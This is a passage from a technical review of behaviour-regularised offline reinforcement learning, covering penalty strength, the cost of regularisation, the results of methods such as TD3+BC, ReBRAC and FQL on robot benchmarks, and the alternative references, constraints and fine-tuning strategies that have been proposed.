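For some tasks, π*_alpha is what the user wants. In one case Liu describes, the reference policy is a prior over action sequences and the reward acts as evidence. If actions have deterministic consequences, the regularised optimum generates the posterior distribution. Researchers have interpreted language model fine-tuning this way, with the original model as the prior. Someone who wants samples from the posterior has no reason to want the single highest-reward answer, so the lower return relative to π* is not a loss. A penalised gap of ε then corresponds to a KL error of ε/alpha between the learned and correct trajectory distributions.

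When outcomes are random, the exact posterior gives lucky outcomes more weight than their true probabilities. Liu shows that learning this posterior can take a number of samples exponential in H/alpha. The regularised optimum keeps the true probabilities and is much easier to learn, but it only approximates the posterior.

The penalty can also represent a real expense, such as retraining staff to follow new rules. Alpha is then a price, and it need not fall as the log grows. The form of the penalty should still match the expense. If a clinic pays a fixed amount for each patient whose treatment changes, total variation describes the expense better than KL does, so a fast rate for the KL objective would concern the wrong quantity.

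In offline learning, the penalty is more often meant to limit errors from scarce data. If the user would not want the penalty with unlimited data, the penalised gap is a misleading measure of success, because a stronger penalty makes a small gap easier to achieve. Liu proves that copying the reference policy, which requires no data, has a penalised gap of at most H³/(8 · alpha). In the earlier example with a good action in 10% of the log, copying the log at alpha = 10 leaves a penalised gap of 0.005 but loses 0.9 of the available return.

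## How large is the cost in experiments?

With neural networks and continuous actions, researchers can't compute the regularised optimum exactly, so they train the same method at several penalty strengths and run each learned policy in a simulator. The scores combine regularisation cost with estimation error, so most experiments can only bound the cost.

### BRAC's comparisons

In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested BRAC on four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, they trained a policy online until it reached a moderate return (4,000 for HalfCheetah and 1,000 for the others). They then ran it under five noise settings to produce five logs of a million steps each. They tried each BRAC variant with five penalty strengths and six learning rates, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

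Wu and colleagues compared four penalties. Two were forms of KL divergence, one using an estimate of the behaviour policy and the other a separately trained discriminator network. The third was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the learned policy into the behaviour policy. The fourth was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of actions sampled from the two policies. None was consistently best when the researchers tuned the strength separately for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 for KL. When they gave KL the settings that suited MMD, KL wrongly looked worse.

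Zhang and colleagues argue that MMD can still fail badly when a log mixes different behaviours. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the simple policy with the lowest MMD may steer straight at it. Wu and colleagues would not have seen this problem, because their logs came mostly from one policy with added noise. They expected the choice of divergence to matter more in contextual bandits and small state spaces.

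Penalising both the values and the policy update did slightly better in most cases than penalising the policy update alone, but it was also slightly more sensitive to its settings. Each version used its own tuned penalty strength, alpha, which makes the comparison fairer than one that uses the same alpha for both.

Wu and colleagues also compared a fixed alpha with the adaptive one from an earlier method, BEAR, which sets a limit on the divergence and raises alpha whenever the policy exceeds it. With BEAR's recommended limit, the policy almost never stayed within it, so alpha kept rising throughout training and the penalty was large in practice. The fixed alpha performed consistently but modestly better. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the adaptive approach, because a fixed alpha does not determine how far the policy ends up from the log.

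Soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm with no behaviour penalty, worked only on HalfCheetah. Plain imitation, the opposite extreme, never beat the partially trained policy that supplied the data, but every method with a tuned penalty did.

### Reading a strength sweep

Return usually rises and then falls when plotted against penalty strength. Low returns under weak penalties mainly reflect estimation error, while those under strong penalties mainly reflect regularisation cost. However, the fall visible in the plot does not equal that cost.

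In the earlier example with 50 actions tried once each, the return is 0.615 at alpha = 0.25, close to its peak, and 0.586 when the learner copies the log. An experimenter would see a fall of only 0.029, even though the regularisation cost grows by 0.047 over that range, because the estimation error shrinks by 0.018. The regularisation cost is already 0.067 at alpha = 0.25, but the experimenter can't see this without knowing that the best action returns 0.70.

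The best possible return is rarely known in robot simulations. D4RL, a widely used collection of logs, scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a trained expert gets 100. Learned policies score 112 on some Hopper logs, so the expert isn't optimal. Success rates have a known maximum of 100%, but a policy that succeeds 30% of the time may fall short because of the penalty, estimation errors or actions missing from the log.

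A sweep gives a lower bound on the total loss at each strength, because the optimum is at least as good as the best policy found. To isolate the regularisation cost, researchers could train on the penalised objective with unlimited new data from the simulator, using a known behaviour policy. They could also enlarge the log and see what loss remains, as Buckman and colleagues did in their gridworld. The robot experiments described here use fixed logs, so they don't separate the two losses.

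### TD3+BC at one strength

TD3+BC, with its single squared-distance penalty, is simple enough that its results are easier to interpret. Fujimoto and Gu used the default setting of 2.5 for 15 D4RL logs, covering three robots and five levels of data quality, with five seeds each. The table averages their scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d:

| Source of the log | Imitation | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
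| Random policy | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Partially trained policy ("medium") | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Training history of the medium policy | 20.9 | 33.3 |
| Medium and expert policies combined | 56.4 | 103.7 |
| Expert policy | 90.9 | 107.9 |

The gain over imitation is largest on the medium and medium-expert logs. On the medium Hopper log, imitation scores 30.0 and TD3+BC scores 99.5, so a policy that only imitates loses at least 69.5 points.

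On expert logs, TD3+BC beats imitation by less than one point on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Nearly all of the average gain comes from Walker2d, where imitation scores 56.0 and TD3+BC scores 105.7. The imitation policy evidently copies the expert poorly on Walker2d, so its low score is not purely due to staying close to the log.

Fujimoto and Gu also list earlier results for BRAC's policy penalty, which scored 3.8, 6.6 and −0.2 on the three expert logs. The cost of regularisation can't explain these scores, because a strong enough penalty would bring the policy close to imitation, which scores 105.2, 111.5 and 56.0. Errors in the value estimates or failed training are more likely causes.

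Fujimoto and Gu replaced the 2.5 with values from 1 to 4, a range that covers only a factor of four in penalty strength. Larger values mean a weaker penalty. Results were almost the same at 2 and 3, but worse on some tasks at 1 or 4. With no penalty, the algorithm did poorly except on some of the random logs.

Small differences in performance between neighbouring regularisation strengths are hard to interpret. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline varied a good deal between episodes, and between evaluations late in training. A policy trained online with the same base algorithm performed much more steadily.

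### ReBRAC and the range of good strengths

Tarasov and colleagues introduced ReBRAC in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). ReBRAC has separate penalty strengths for the policy update (the actor) and the value estimates (the critic), whereas the original BRAC used the same strength for both. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly ReBRAC with an actor strength of 1 and a critic strength of 0. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger training batches on some tasks and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to stabilise training. An improvement over TD3+BC therefore can't be attributed to the separate penalties alone.

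Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, re-implemented ReBRAC and tuned it on OGBench, a newer and generally harder set of simulated tasks. The robots navigate mazes or handle objects, and the logged episodes come from robots pursuing random goals. To succeed, a learner has to combine useful parts of different episodes. Park and colleagues tuned the actor penalty first, trying strengths from 0.003 to 1, because Tarasov and colleagues had found it far more important than the critic penalty. They then tried critic strengths from 0 to 0.1.

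They also tested their own method, Flow Q-Learning (FQL). Many earlier methods use Gaussian policies, which centre on a single typical action. FQL instead trains a flow policy, a generative network that turns random noise into an action and can reproduce several distinct kinds of action. This network only imitates the log. A second network maximises estimated value minus alpha times the squared distance between its actions and those of the first.

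The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five tasks per environment and eight seeds:

| Environment | Best actor strength for ReBRAC | Imitation | ReBRAC | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 0.003 | 11 | 81 | 79 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0.003 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 0.01 | 2 | 22 | 58 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ant playing soccer | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
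| One cube | 1 | 5 | 91 | 96 |
| Two cubes | 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 29 |
| Scene with several objects | 0.1 | 5 | 41 | 56 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 0.3 | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0.3 | 0 | 14 | 17 |

Imitation succeeds 3% of the time on average, compared with 31% for ReBRAC and 44% for FQL, so pure imitation loses at least 40 percentage points on these logs. Some of that loss may come from the imitation baseline's Gaussian policy, which is poor at copying a mix of behaviours.

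ReBRAC's best actor strength varies across tasks by a factor of more than 300. Differences in reward scale don't explain this, because ReBRAC normalises the value estimates in the actor's objective. The best strengths for the ant mazes and the single cube are at opposite ends of the range that Park and colleagues searched, so the true spread could be wider.

### How sharp the peak is

Park and colleagues also varied FQL's own alpha on three tasks and concluded that it was the method's most important setting and needed tuning for each environment. They published the results as training curves without exact numbers, so *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reran the sweep alongside one for its own method. It found that alpha was its own method's most important setting too, as did *Reversal Q-Learning* (2026) on five OGBench tasks. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) needed a coarse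 search from 1 to 1,000 and then a finer one, and the best value differed significantly between tasks.

*Q-Flow* (2026) gives exact scores for another flow-based method, at its chosen setting and one step to either side. The parameter λ balances imitation against estimated value. The table shows success rates over eight seeds, with λ in brackets:

| Task | One step lower | Chosen setting | One step higher |
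|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 98% (0.1) | 95% (0.2) | 93% (0.5) |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 61% (0.5) | 87% (1) | 5% (2) |
| Two cubes | 12% (1) | 27% (2) | 28% (5) |
| 4×4 puzzle | 6% (10) | 19% (20) | 20% (50) |

In the ant maze, varying λ over a fivefold range hardly affects success, but in the humanoid maze, doubling λ lowers the success rate from 87% to 5%. On the cube and puzzle tasks, raising λ by one step does no harm, but lowering it by one step cuts successes by more than half.

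*Q-Flow* is inconsistent about whether a higher or lower λ means a stronger penalty. One passage in its appendix says that guidance by the value estimates gets stronger as λ increases, while another describes a low λ of 0.3 as strong guidance. The scores therefore show how steep the peak can be, but not whether the 5% comes from too much regularisation or too little.

A stronger penalty may not keep the policy closer to the log. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the CQL penalty, alpha, on OGBench's two-cube environment and measured how often the policy's actions fell outside a region meant to contain 95% of an imitation policy's actions. The actions fell outside this region least often at alpha = 2, but success peaked at alpha = 10. Above alpha = 10, success fell even though the policy moved no closer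 to the log.

Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty lowers all the value estimates and compresses the differences between them, so the estimates no longer separate good actions from bad ones. If so, part of the fall in performance under a strong penalty is a failure of value learning. In the exact tabular version of CQL, a stronger penalty would always keep the policy at least as close to the logged behaviour as a weaker one would.

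Performance can also be poor at every regularisation strength. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) continued training offline policies online after discarding the original log. They varied the imitation weight from a tenth of its default to ten times the default, with three seeds per task, and performance collapsed at every weight. Without the original log, the imitation term pulled the policies towards their own recent actions, a problem that changing the weight could not fix.

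### Random, mixed and expert data

The best penalty strength depends on the quality of the logged data. With random data, the behaviour policy is a poor guide, and a weak penalty or none may be best, as in some of Fujimoto and Gu's tests. With expert data, departing from the logged behaviour can improve return only slightly, so a strong penalty loses little.

Park and colleagues' settings for a simulated robotic hand fit this pattern. One of their comparison methods, FBRAC, trains a flow policy directly on estimated value minus an imitation penalty. They tried strengths from 1,000 to 30,000 on four tasks (spinning a pen, opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball), each with three kinds of log:

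| Log | Best strength for FBRAC |
|---|---|
| Expert policy | 30,000 on all four tasks |
| Human demonstrations | 30,000 on all four tasks |
| Human demonstrations mixed with runs of a policy that imitates them | 10,000 on three tasks, 3,000 on the fourth |

The human logs are small, which is another reason to use a strong penalty. However, FBRAC does not normalise its value estimates, which tend to be larger for logs with higher returns. This may explain some of the difference in the best penalty strength between the expert and mixed logs. The best strength for the expert and human logs could also be above 30,000, since that was the highest tested.

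On the expert logs for the door, hammer and ball tasks, imitation scores 105, 127 and 108, while FQL with tuned regularisation strength scores 104, 125 and 107. FQL clearly improves on imitation only on the pen task, where it scores 142 to imitation's 110. If a log comes from an expert, learning from rewards may add nothing to imitation.

Logs that mix expert data with random data are harder, because the penalty also pulls the policy towards the random actions. Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on logs with equal amounts of each. It scored 101.9 on HalfCheetah and 112.2 on Hopper, close to its scores on expert data alone. On Walker2d it scored only 28.8, compared with 105.7 on expert data alone. CQL scored 100.3 on the same mixed log. Imitation did badly on the Walker2d expert log, and Fujimoto and Gu suspect this explains TD3+BC's result.

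### What tuning in the simulator hides

For most published scores, researchers chose the regularisation strength by running the learned policies in the simulator. A clinic or company with only logged data can't do this. If it picks a worse strength, it loses more return than the published results suggest.

In *Q-Flow*, average success over the four tasks is 57% at the chosen settings. It falls to 44% if every setting is one step too low and to about 37% if every setting is one step too high. A user without a simulator could easily miss by more than one step, because the best strengths vary so widely between environments.

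Choosing the best of many noisy results also inflates the reported score. For each variant and robot, Wu and colleagues compared 30 combinations of regularisation strength and learning rate, then reported the best combination's average over the same five logs they had used to choose it. If all 30 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the chosen one's score would be about two standard errors too high on average. In practice the combinations differ in quality, so the inflation is probably smaller.

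Fujimoto and Gu's protocol is closer to what an offline user would face. They tuned TD3+BC on two Hopper logs, using one seed that they left out of the final results, and then used the same regularisation strength for all 15 logs. This worked well on similar robots but not on D4RL's ant mazes. With the strength unchanged, TD3+BC scored 79 and 71 on the two logs for the smallest maze, 11 and 3 for the medium one, and almost zero for the largest. Park and colleagues list scores of 52 and 64 for ReBRAC on the largest maze. ReBRAC used different networks and was run on newer versions of the logs, so tuning accounts for only part of the difference.

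Wu and colleagues checked whether the learned value estimates could replace the simulator for choosing settings. The estimates were not a good indicator of true performance, even when they stayed within a reasonable range. In early tests with much smaller logs, the researchers also struggled to find settings that worked consistently across random seeds. Users with little data, who most need a penalty, may therefore have the most trouble choosing its strength.

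As rules of thumb, Fujimoto and Gu suggest strengthening the penalty if the value estimates diverge and weakening it if the policy performs much like the behaviour policy. A user can check for divergence from the log alone, but comparing performance requires running the policy. Someone who can't run it is therefore more likely to notice a penalty that is too weak than one that is too strong, and may lose more performance to regularisation than necessary.

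## Which changes to the method lower the cost?

The linear bound on the regularisation cost is alpha times the divergence of π* from the reference policy. Choosing a reference closer to π* lowers this bound, as does reducing alpha where the penalty does more harm than good. Researchers have also replaced the divergence with looser constraints that do not depend on how rare an action is. Each change weakens the protection against estimation error in some way.

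### A better reference policy

The argument behind the linear bound holds for any reference policy ρ, not only for π_b:

J(π*) − J(π*_alpha) ≤ alpha · KL(π*‖ρ)

where π*_alpha is now the regularised optimum for ρ. If the reference takes the best action half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.69. In a long task the saving applies at every step.

In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested how much the reference policy matters. They ranked the episodes in four Hopper and Walker2d logs by return and cloned the top, middle and bottom 5%. They then trained TD3 separately with a penalty for departing from each clone. Using the top clone as the reference produced a better policy than using the bottom clone on all four logs, and every learned policy performed about as well as its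 reference or better.

Selecting by return works less well when outcomes depend heavily on chance. If the clinic kept only the records of patients who recovered, B's share of the log would rise from 20% to just 23%, because many patients recover on A too.

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, conservative policy iteration (CPI), improves the reference without selecting episodes. It starts with the behaviour policy as the reference, finds the best policy under a KL penalty, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats. For a single decision with known rewards, each round multiplies the odds of a better action by the same factor, so t rounds at strength alpha produce the regularised optimum for strength alpha/t. In the clinic, five rounds at alpha = 0.1 raise B's share from 20% to 97%, but no round can add treatment C.

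For sequences of decisions, Hu and colleagues prove that CPI converges to the best policy that uses only logged actions. With a suitable alpha, the remaining gap after t rounds is at most √(2 · log|A|/t)/(1 − γ)². This bound shrinks slowly, taking about 280 million rounds to fall below 1 with four actions and γ = 0.99. In practice, CPI did much better than the bound on a 7×7 grid where the behaviour policy moved towards the goal only 20% of the time. It found the shortest path at every regularisation strength tested, while a fixed behaviour penalty failed at the larger ones.

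Every round of refinement uses the same log, so it also acts on the same estimation errors again. In the example with 50 actions tried once each, CPI at alpha = 0.25 returns 0.615 after one round, 0.587 after two and 0.491 after three, while copying the log returns 0.586. The third-round policy is the same one that an ordinary penalty of 0.083 would give, and it chooses a lucky action half the time.

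With neural networks, the policy can also drift to unlogged actions, because a few training steps don't solve each round's problem exactly. When Hu and colleagues removed the original behaviour penalty, their method performed poorly. Their practical version splits the penalty, with a share λ tying the policy to the latest reference and the rest tying it to the log. They mostly set λ to 0.5 or 0.7. In a single decision, this version converges to the regularised optimum for a penalty strength of (1 − λ) · alpha, so part of its advantage comes from a weaker penalty.

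Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SelfBC*, use a slow-moving average of the learner's own past policies as the reference. They start from a policy trained with an ordinary behaviour penalty and then remove the direct tie to the log. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement when the reference moves a fraction κ of the way to the new policy. Leaving out constants, the bound is

κ · (estimated gain) − κ² · (change in policy) − κ · (reference's distance from the log) − κ · (error in modelling the log)

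Moving the reference more slowly makes the κ² term small compared with the gain, but the distance term shrinks only as fast as the gain does, so no κ guarantees an improvement once the reference is far enough from the log. In the experiments, faster-moving references moved away from the log sooner, and scores fell when the distance became too large.

SelfBC averages 94.1 over 12 D4RL logs, compared with 82.7 for TD3+BC. These are newer versions of the logs, and TD3+BC scores 59 on the new medium Hopper log, compared with the 99.5 that Fujimoto and Gu reported. Choosing the best starting policy by hand raised SelfBC's average to 97.3, but a user without a simulator couldn't make that choice.

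### Looser constraints

A support constraint forbids actions missing from the log but does not penalise rare ones. When the rewards are known, it gives the best policy that uses only logged actions, so the only remaining cost comes from the actions it excludes.

However, like Mao and colleagues' method, the constraint does not protect against the lucky actions in the 50-action example. Requiring an action to make up at least 1% of the log would exclude all fifty and leave no shortfall. But it would also exclude a truly excellent action that made up one record in a thousand.

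Practical methods only approximate a support constraint. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods. BEAR relies on the observation that MMD behaves like a distance between supports when computed from a few sampled actions. Supported policy optimisation (SPOT) instead uses an explicit estimate of how densely the log covers an action.

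Ran and colleagues' own method, PRDC, also lets the policy borrow actions from similar states. For a state s and a proposed action a, it searches the whole log for the pair (ŝ, â) with the smallest value of

β² · ‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖²

and pulls the proposed action towards â. A very large β makes the method equivalent to imitation. At β = 0, the policy can use any action from anywhere in the log. In between, PRDC can reduce the part of the cost that comes from missing actions. If the doctors gave C only to patients over 70, for example, the learner could consider it for a similar patient aged 69.

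Ran and colleagues demonstrated this on a line of 102 cells with a reward only at the right-hand end. The logged actions were full steps left or right. When the log contained equal numbers of each, BEAR's policy stayed almost still because it chose actions close to their average. When only 1% of the logged steps went right, TD3+BC always went left. PRDC reached the goal in all 50 trials even with the hardest log, in which every second cell had no steps to the right and the other cells had only 1%. It succeeded because once the proposed action leans to the right, its nearest neighbour is a step right, however rare such steps are.

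PRDC suits a task where going right is correct in every cell. It may suit a clinic less well, because two patients with similar records can react very differently to a drug. PRDC also ignores how many records support an action, so a single record with a lucky outcome can pull the policy towards its action. The β setting has to balance these risks. On the robot logs, values from 1 to 5 worked well, but 0.1 and 1,000 did not. Averaging the actions of two or four neighbours did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

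Ran and colleagues' bound on PRDC's loss includes the largest distance between the optimal action and the behaviour policy's action, so the guarantee is weak when the behaviour policy is poor. They note that the loss can be zero if the nearest logged pair always contains the optimal action, but a practitioner can't check this from the log.

### A strength that varies

A single alpha may constrain the learned policy too much in some states and too little in others. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, divide alpha in each state by the ratio of the learned policy's visit frequency to the behaviour policy's. This weakens the penalty in states that the learned policy visits more often than the behaviour policy does.

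In the earlier task of ten decisions, the optimal policy reaches the last decision on course 512 times as often as the logged behaviour does, so the penalty's strength there falls to alpha/512. This removes most of the penalty for staying on course, but the log has few records of that state. Xu and colleagues describe states with weaker penalties as high-confidence, but the visitation ratio does not measure how accurate the estimates are.

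The paper's method also drops the policy's own entropy from the KL penalty and uses the behaviour policy's values. For a single decision, it always takes the action with the highest r(a) + alpha · log π_b(a). In the clinic, that action is B when alpha is below 0.072 and A when alpha is above 0.072. At alpha = 0.1 the return is 0.50, which is worse than the doctors' 0.52, although the paper claims that the method is guaranteed to improve on the behaviour policy.

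The method averages 76.4 over 15 robot logs, while BRAC's two versions average about 25. Much of the difference comes from BRAC failing to train, as on one Hopper log where the method scores 98.9 and BRAC scores 0.6. The ablation is more informative. Returns fell when Xu and colleagues removed only the visitation ratio.

Zhou, Li and Qu (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Behavior Regularization*, vary the penalty by action. They mix the usual value estimate with a cautious substitute, which is the average logged value in that state minus a penalty for distance from the logged actions. The substitute's weight is

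c · u / (π_b(a|s) + c · u)

where u is the probability of the action under a uniform policy and c is a setting, 0.15 by default. In the clinic, the substitute makes up 6% of the estimate for A, 20% for B and 100% for C. The method never has to model the behaviour policy, because training on a mix of logged and random actions produces these weights automatically.

In the 50-action example, the substitute has a weight of 75% for each lucky action and less than 1% for the best one. Even without the distance penalty, this lowers a lucky action's estimate from 1.00 to 0.689, just below the best action's 0.699, so the learner chooses correctly. At c = 0.1, the lucky estimate is 0.723, and the learner chooses wrongly unless the distance penalty makes up the difference. The right c depends on the number of records, which the weight doesn't reflect.

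On 12 robot logs, the method's average score is 87.0, compared with 80.2 for TD3+BC. Most of the improvement is on logs that mix several policies, but on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log the score falls from 89.1 to 76.5.

Alpha can also vary between datasets or over time. Like Park and colleagues, Hu and colleagues used a larger alpha for expert logs. *Improving TD3-BC* lowers the weight on imitation in an extra phase after the main training ends, which gives the policy more freedom. Waiting until training has settled can make learning more stable, but it adds no information. For a single decision with fixed estimates, the final policy depends only on the final alpha.

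### Replacing the logged action

Three methods from 2026 change what the penalty compares the policy with, how it treats different probability ratios, or whether the policy network learns from values.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy penalised for its squared distance from suboptimal logged actions stays suboptimal at any positive penalty strength, alpha. In the paper's test problem, the reward is −‖a‖² for a two-dimensional action a, and the logged actions centre on (2, 2). The penalised policy sets both coordinates to 2 · alpha/(1 + alpha), so it loses 8 · alpha²/(1 + alpha)² in reward, which is 2 at alpha = 1 and 0.066 at alpha = 0.1. The proof relies on the best action being inside the permitted range. If the best action is at the edge of that range, as in Ran and colleagues' line of cells, a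 weak enough penalty can leave the policy exactly optimal.

Starting halfway through training, the proposed remedy compares each logged action with an alternative from a slow-moving copy of the policy. The alternative replaces the logged action as the imitation target if moving towards it better matches the direction in which estimated value rises. The alternative gets less weight when its estimated value is far from the state's average, relative to the spread of logged values.

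With this change, TD3+BC's average over nine robot logs rises from 75.3 to 87.7. Removing unhelpful logged actions without replacing them gives only 78.7. Replacing them without the shrinking weight gives 74.3, which is worse than making no change. This unweighted replacement lowers the average on the three medium-expert logs from 99.6 to about 81, but it helps on the other six. The shrinking weight therefore matters most where the logged actions are already good.

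### Penalising high and low ratios differently

The flexible f-divergence that Wang and colleagues proposed for mixed-skill logs joins two penalty functions at a threshold. One applies to actions that are much more frequent under the policy than in the log, and the other applies to the rest. During training, the method sets the functions' weights using the cosine similarity between a cloned policy's action probabilities and the exponential of the estimated advantages. A similarity of 0.8 gives a weight of 1.25 above the threshold and 5 below it, and a similarity of 0.2 swaps the two weights.

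The penalty on taking an action more often is therefore weakest when the actions with the highest estimated values are already the most common in the log. It is stronger when less common actions have higher estimated values, which may be because the behaviour policy is poor or because the estimates are wrong. If the behaviour policy is poor, the stronger penalty adds to the regularisation cost.

Wang and colleagues tested the new penalty in OptiDICE, an existing method that penalises occupancies. They used 22 logs, most of which mixed data from 2, 4 or 10 policies of different skill. The new penalty raised the score on 17 logs and the average from 64.4 to 73.3. The largest gains were about 30 points, on two HalfCheetah logs and a log of humans spinning a pen. The score on one Hopper log fell from 45.2 to 40.8. No pair of penalty functions was best across robots and algorithms, so the user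 still has to choose a pair.

### Choosing among imitated actions

Lin and colleagues remove the penalty from policy training. They train one network only to imitate the actions in the log and another only to estimate values. When the agent acts, the imitation network generates N actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value.

The number of candidates, N, replaces alpha. An action with a share p of the log appears among the N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the agent can take it at most N times as often as it appears in the log. In the clinic, ten candidates include B 89% of the time and never include C, which gives a return of 0.589.

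In the 50-action example, a lucky action wins whenever it is among the candidates:

| Candidates | Chance of including a lucky action | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.114 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.035 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.054 |
| 50 | 51% | 0.205 |

With five candidates, the shortfall is less than half the 0.084 obtained with the best KL penalty. The agent chooses only by which estimate is higher, so it rarely takes the 0.5 action when the 0.7 action is available. With 50 candidates, most of the protection is lost.

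Lin and colleagues compared this approach with joint training on 30 OGBench tasks. With values from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating unlogged actions, average success rose from 47.9% to 68.5%. Ordinary Q-learning did better than IQL in most environments, although it has no safeguard of its own against overestimating the value of unlogged actions. The approach also lets users change N without retraining.

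### Scores on the same nine logs

Several of these methods have published scores on the same nine D4RL logs: medium, medium-replay and medium-expert for each of three robots. The averages are:

| Method | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | none | 75.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | strength varies by action | 81.9 |
| SPOT | support constraint | 85.9 |
| TD3+BC with proximal action replacement | new imitation targets | 87.7 |
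| ReBRAC | fixed reference, more tuning and different networks | 88.5 |
| SSAR | strength varies by state | 89.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | moving-average reference | 89.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | refined reference | 89.9 |
| Ran and colleagues | nearest logged pair | 90.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, two policies | the better policy serves as the reference | 91.1 |

ReBRAC keeps the policy close to the logged actions throughout training, yet it scores within three points of the best method. Much of the improvement over TD3+BC may therefore be achievable with better tuning and networks, without changing the reference or the constraint. The ranking among the top methods is uncertain, because scores on a single log can vary by more than ten points between seeds and settings were chosen separately for each paper.

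PRDC shows a larger improvement over TD3+BC in ant mazes, where a learner has to combine parts of different episodes. Ran and colleagues report an average of 75.9 over six mazes, compared with 24.3 for TD3+BC. But on the two logs for the largest maze, PRDC scores 55 and 50, no better overall than the 52 and 64 that Park and colleagues list for ReBRAC.

### Fine-tuning with new data

Once a learner can act, it can correct overestimates with new data instead of relying on the penalty. In the 50-action example, 20 new trials of each lucky action would leave less than a 1% chance that any of them still looked as good as the 0.7 action. The 300 trials would produce about 120 fewer successes than taking the best action every time.

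Removing the penalty as soon as new data arrive can still make the policy collapse. Islam and colleagues discarded the original log before fine-tuning and found that ReBRAC collapsed both with and without its imitation penalty. FQL's success fell to zero when they disconnected its acting network from the one that had learned to imitate the log.

Islam and colleagues succeeded by freezing the imitation network at the end of offline training and continuing to use it, so it still represented the original log instead of the agent's recent actions. In FQL, the acting network was still trained to stay close to the frozen network. In a related method, IFQL, the agent used the updated value estimates to choose among actions generated by the frozen network, much as in Lin and colleagues' approach.

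The earlier the imitation training stopped, the better the final success rate tended to be after a million online steps:

| Imitation training stops after | Two cubes | Ant playing soccer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 85% | 71% |
| 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

The results use three seeds per task, so the small differences between the middle rows may be noise. Collecting 25,000 steps with the offline policy before fine-tuning also prevented the collapse, but stopping imitation training gave better results.

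The frozen network has to represent several kinds of action. When Islam and colleagues replaced IFQL's flow policy with a Gaussian one, fine-tuning failed. But it can work even when the log is poor. After training on a noisy cube log and an exploratory ant-maze log, IFQL improved beyond its offline performance with the network still frozen.

Freezing often brought performance close to that of agents that kept the original log, but it also preserves the gaps in the log. In the clinic, a frozen imitation network would never propose C, however many new patients arrived, so the 0.10 of lost return would remain until the clinic decided to try C on some patients.
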